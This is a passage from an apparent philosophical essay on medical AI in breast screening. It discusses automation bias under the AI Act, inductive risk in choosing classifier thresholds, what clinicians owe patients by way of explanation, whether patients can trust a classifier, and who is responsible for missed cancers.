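Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that requiring awareness of automation bias will achieve much. The Act places this duty on the vendor, although the bias arises where people use the system and depends partly on how their organisation works. Enforcement is also difficult, because proving that someone relied too much on an output often requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. They suggest that the technical standards should refer to current research on how people use AI.

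Their point about proof is weaker for screening, because biopsies and follow-up eventually show which outputs should have been accepted. A hospital that stored first readings, outputs and final decisions could use them to estimate over-reliance. A more serious gap is that Article 14 mentions only over-reliance. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the classifier's output too little weight and misjudged what it added to their own reading. A warning about automation bias wouldn't have corrected either mistake, and might have led them to give the output even less weight.

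### Does a justified belief settle what to do?

Durán and Jongsma hold that evidence for a prediction is not enough to justify acting on it. In their example, two doctors accept the same sepsis prediction but disagree about antibiotics, because they weigh the harms differently and so have different thresholds for acting.

Schmidt and Blatt think the stakes may also affect whether the belief is justified, a position called pragmatic encroachment. In a well-known example they use, you put off depositing a cheque because you remember that your bank opens on Saturdays. If missing the deposit would cost you a small fine, most people would say you know the bank will be open. If missing it would be disastrous, they may say you don't know until you check the opening hours. By the same reasoning, a classifier used for serious diagnoses would need a higher rate of true outputs to count as reliable.

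Opponents can explain the example without changing the standard for belief. The memory supports the same probability in both versions, but checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would be serious. This explanation seems better for a clinician who works with probabilities. If high stakes made her less confident in an estimated 13% risk of cancer and also raised her threshold for surgery, she would be counting the stakes twice. Schmidt and Blatt are still right that high stakes require better evidence. A hospital should want a more precise estimate of a classifier's accuracy before using the classifier to rule out cancer in patients with symptoms than before using it to sort a reading list.

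### The value judgment inside an operating threshold

The stakes also matter before the clinician sees any output, because someone has already chosen the score that counts as positive. The figures in the study with two operating thresholds imply that about 79 of every 10,000 women had cancer. The lower threshold found about four more of these cancers than the higher one but raised about 130 more false alarms. Choosing the lower threshold therefore means judging that finding one more cancer is worth about 32 more false alarms.

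Inductive risk is the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because how much evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) extended the argument to how scientists describe their evidence. In her example, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the poison dioxin, disagreed about which showed tumours. Calling borderline slides cancerous leads to more false alarms, while calling them non-cancerous leads to more missed dangers. Experts who label borderline images to train a classifier face the same choice, so adjusting its operating threshold later may not fully undo their judgment.

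Patients may weigh the harms differently from whoever set the threshold. In the example, the women who scored between the two thresholds had about a 3% chance of cancer. A woman with an action threshold of 2% would want to be recalled. A woman who minded a needless recall twice as much would have a threshold of about 4% and would not want to be recalled. The classifier gives both women the same result, and neither can tell from the word "positive" that the result depended on someone else's view of the harms.

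Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave decisions to others. For classifiers, this would mean showing a calibrated risk instead of a yes-or-no call. This works well where a doctor and patient discuss treatment. But it wouldn't remove judgments built into the labels, and a screening programme can't practically ask every woman for her threshold before reading her mammogram. A programme can, however, publish the trade-off and involve patients in choosing it. The EDITH researchers did something similar when they consulted patient and public representatives on how many extra recalls to accept.

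In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue that people control a medical AI system only if its behaviour responds to the reasons and values of everyone relevant, including patients. A fixed threshold that nobody discussed with patients fails this test even if a doctor can override each output. But patients disagree, so no single threshold can satisfy all of them. The requirement is more realistic if it means that patients have a say in the policy and can depart from it in their own care.

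### What does the clinician owe the patient by way of explanation?

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision-making* (2021), Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that opaque AI conflicts with shared decision-making. A doctor who doesn't know why a system reached its conclusion can't explain it to the patient. Without understanding the recommendation, she can't compare it with her values, so she can't properly take part in the decision.

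Durán and Jongsma would reply that it is enough to explain the options and their risks. Some of the articles that Schuitmaker and colleagues reviewed take a middle position. They compare AI to the side effects of a treatment and say the doctor should be able to tell patients when a prediction came from AI and what it means for them.

For a recall, the radiologist can simply say that a classifier marked an area, that she saw nothing suspicious there, that about one in eight women with such a mark has cancer, and that another test will help settle it. The test will soon give both of them a reason they can examine. If a doctor proposed surgery on the classifier's output alone, the patient would have no such reason before the harm was done, and she could fairly demand more. Schmidt and Blatt likewise doubt that reliability can replace explanation in every sensitive use. A woman whose mammogram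 was read only by a classifier also deserves to know that, since a "normal" result leads to no further test.

### Can anyone trust a classifier?

Explanations are also supposed to help patients trust their doctors. Hatherley argues that an AI system can be reliable but can't be an object of trust, because trust is more than reliance. A burglar who has watched a homeowner's routine relies on her to leave at nine on Monday, but he doesn't trust her. A man with a chronic illness does trust the doctor who has supported him for 15 years.

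Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance in several ways. Russell Hardin held that I trust someone only if I believe she takes my interests into account because they are mine. For Annette Baier and Karen Jones, trust involves relying on another person's goodwill. Others say that trusting someone means holding that she ought to do what we count on her to do, so that we can blame her if she doesn't. A classifier has no motives or goodwill, and blaming it for a missed cancer would be pointless. Hatherley concludes that if doctors must defer to more accurate machines, patients will depend on something they can't trust, and their relationships with doctors will become shallower.

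One response is that accuracy is what matters. Hatherley quotes Alex John London and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who both connect trust with how well a system performs. This answers whether to believe an output, since goodwill doesn't make a mammogram reading more accurate, but not Hatherley's concern about the patient, who may value both care and accuracy in a doctor.

Ferrario, Loi and Viganò replied to him in *Trust does not need to be human* (2021). They argue that trusting a medical AI means relying on it with little monitoring or control, which doesn't require the AI to have motives. A busy radiologist can trust a classifier in this sense. But recall rates can double after a change of machine, so her trust is reasonable only if somebody else is monitoring the classifier.

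This suggests another reply, which Hatherley leaves open because he discusses only trust between individuals. A patient can trust her doctor and the hospital to choose a good classifier, watch for its failures and act in her interest when one occurs. Patients already rely on blood tests in this way, and Hatherley accepts that AI used as one more tool would have little effect on trust. His concern is strongest where a doctor passes on results that she can't question and nobody in the hospital monitors them.

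### Who answers for a mistake?

A patient who can't blame the classifier will look to the people involved with it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe several ways responsibility can be lost. There may be nobody who can fairly be blamed, the doctor may be unable to justify the decision to her patient, or she may no longer be able to meet her profession's standards. They note that developers, managers, doctors and patients can all share control of a system. At least one person must understand what the system can actually do and accept responsibility for its behaviour.

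The clinicians Dlugatch and colleagues interviewed saw final responsibility as theirs. One obstetrician said that in court "you can't say, 'Oh the computer told me it's okay.'" That attitude is admirable, but a hospital could exploit it. If a classifier is more accurate than the doctor and she can't check its output, making her answer for every error means blaming her for something she can't control.

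A clinician's responsibility should depend on what she could reasonably have known, not just on whether the output turned out to be correct. When the arbitrators studied by Warren and colleagues overruled the classifier because earlier images showed no change, they had a good reason, even if the woman turned out to have cancer. An arbitrator who dismissed a mark because she disliked computers would deserve criticism whether or not the woman had cancer. Similarly, a doctor who follows an output on an image that she knows the classifier wasn't built to read has been careless, even if the output is correct.

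Courts and managers may find this hard to apply, because they mostly see the cases that ended badly. Most of the women whose arbitrators overruled the classifier stayed free of cancer and would have had no cause to complain. A radiologist who knows that an ignored alert will appear in the file may protect herself by recalling too many women. The obstetricians in the interviews said that fear of litigation already contributes to their caution. If clinicians recorded their reason for each override, a reviewer could judge that reason as well as the outcome.

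For other errors, the vendor is responsible if it hid a known weakness, and the hospital is responsible if it ignored a jump in recalls after an upgrade. Some errors are nobody's fault, because even a good classifier misses some cancers. The service that chose the classifier and its threshold still owes an explanation to the women whose cancers were missed, and it is in the best position to give one.
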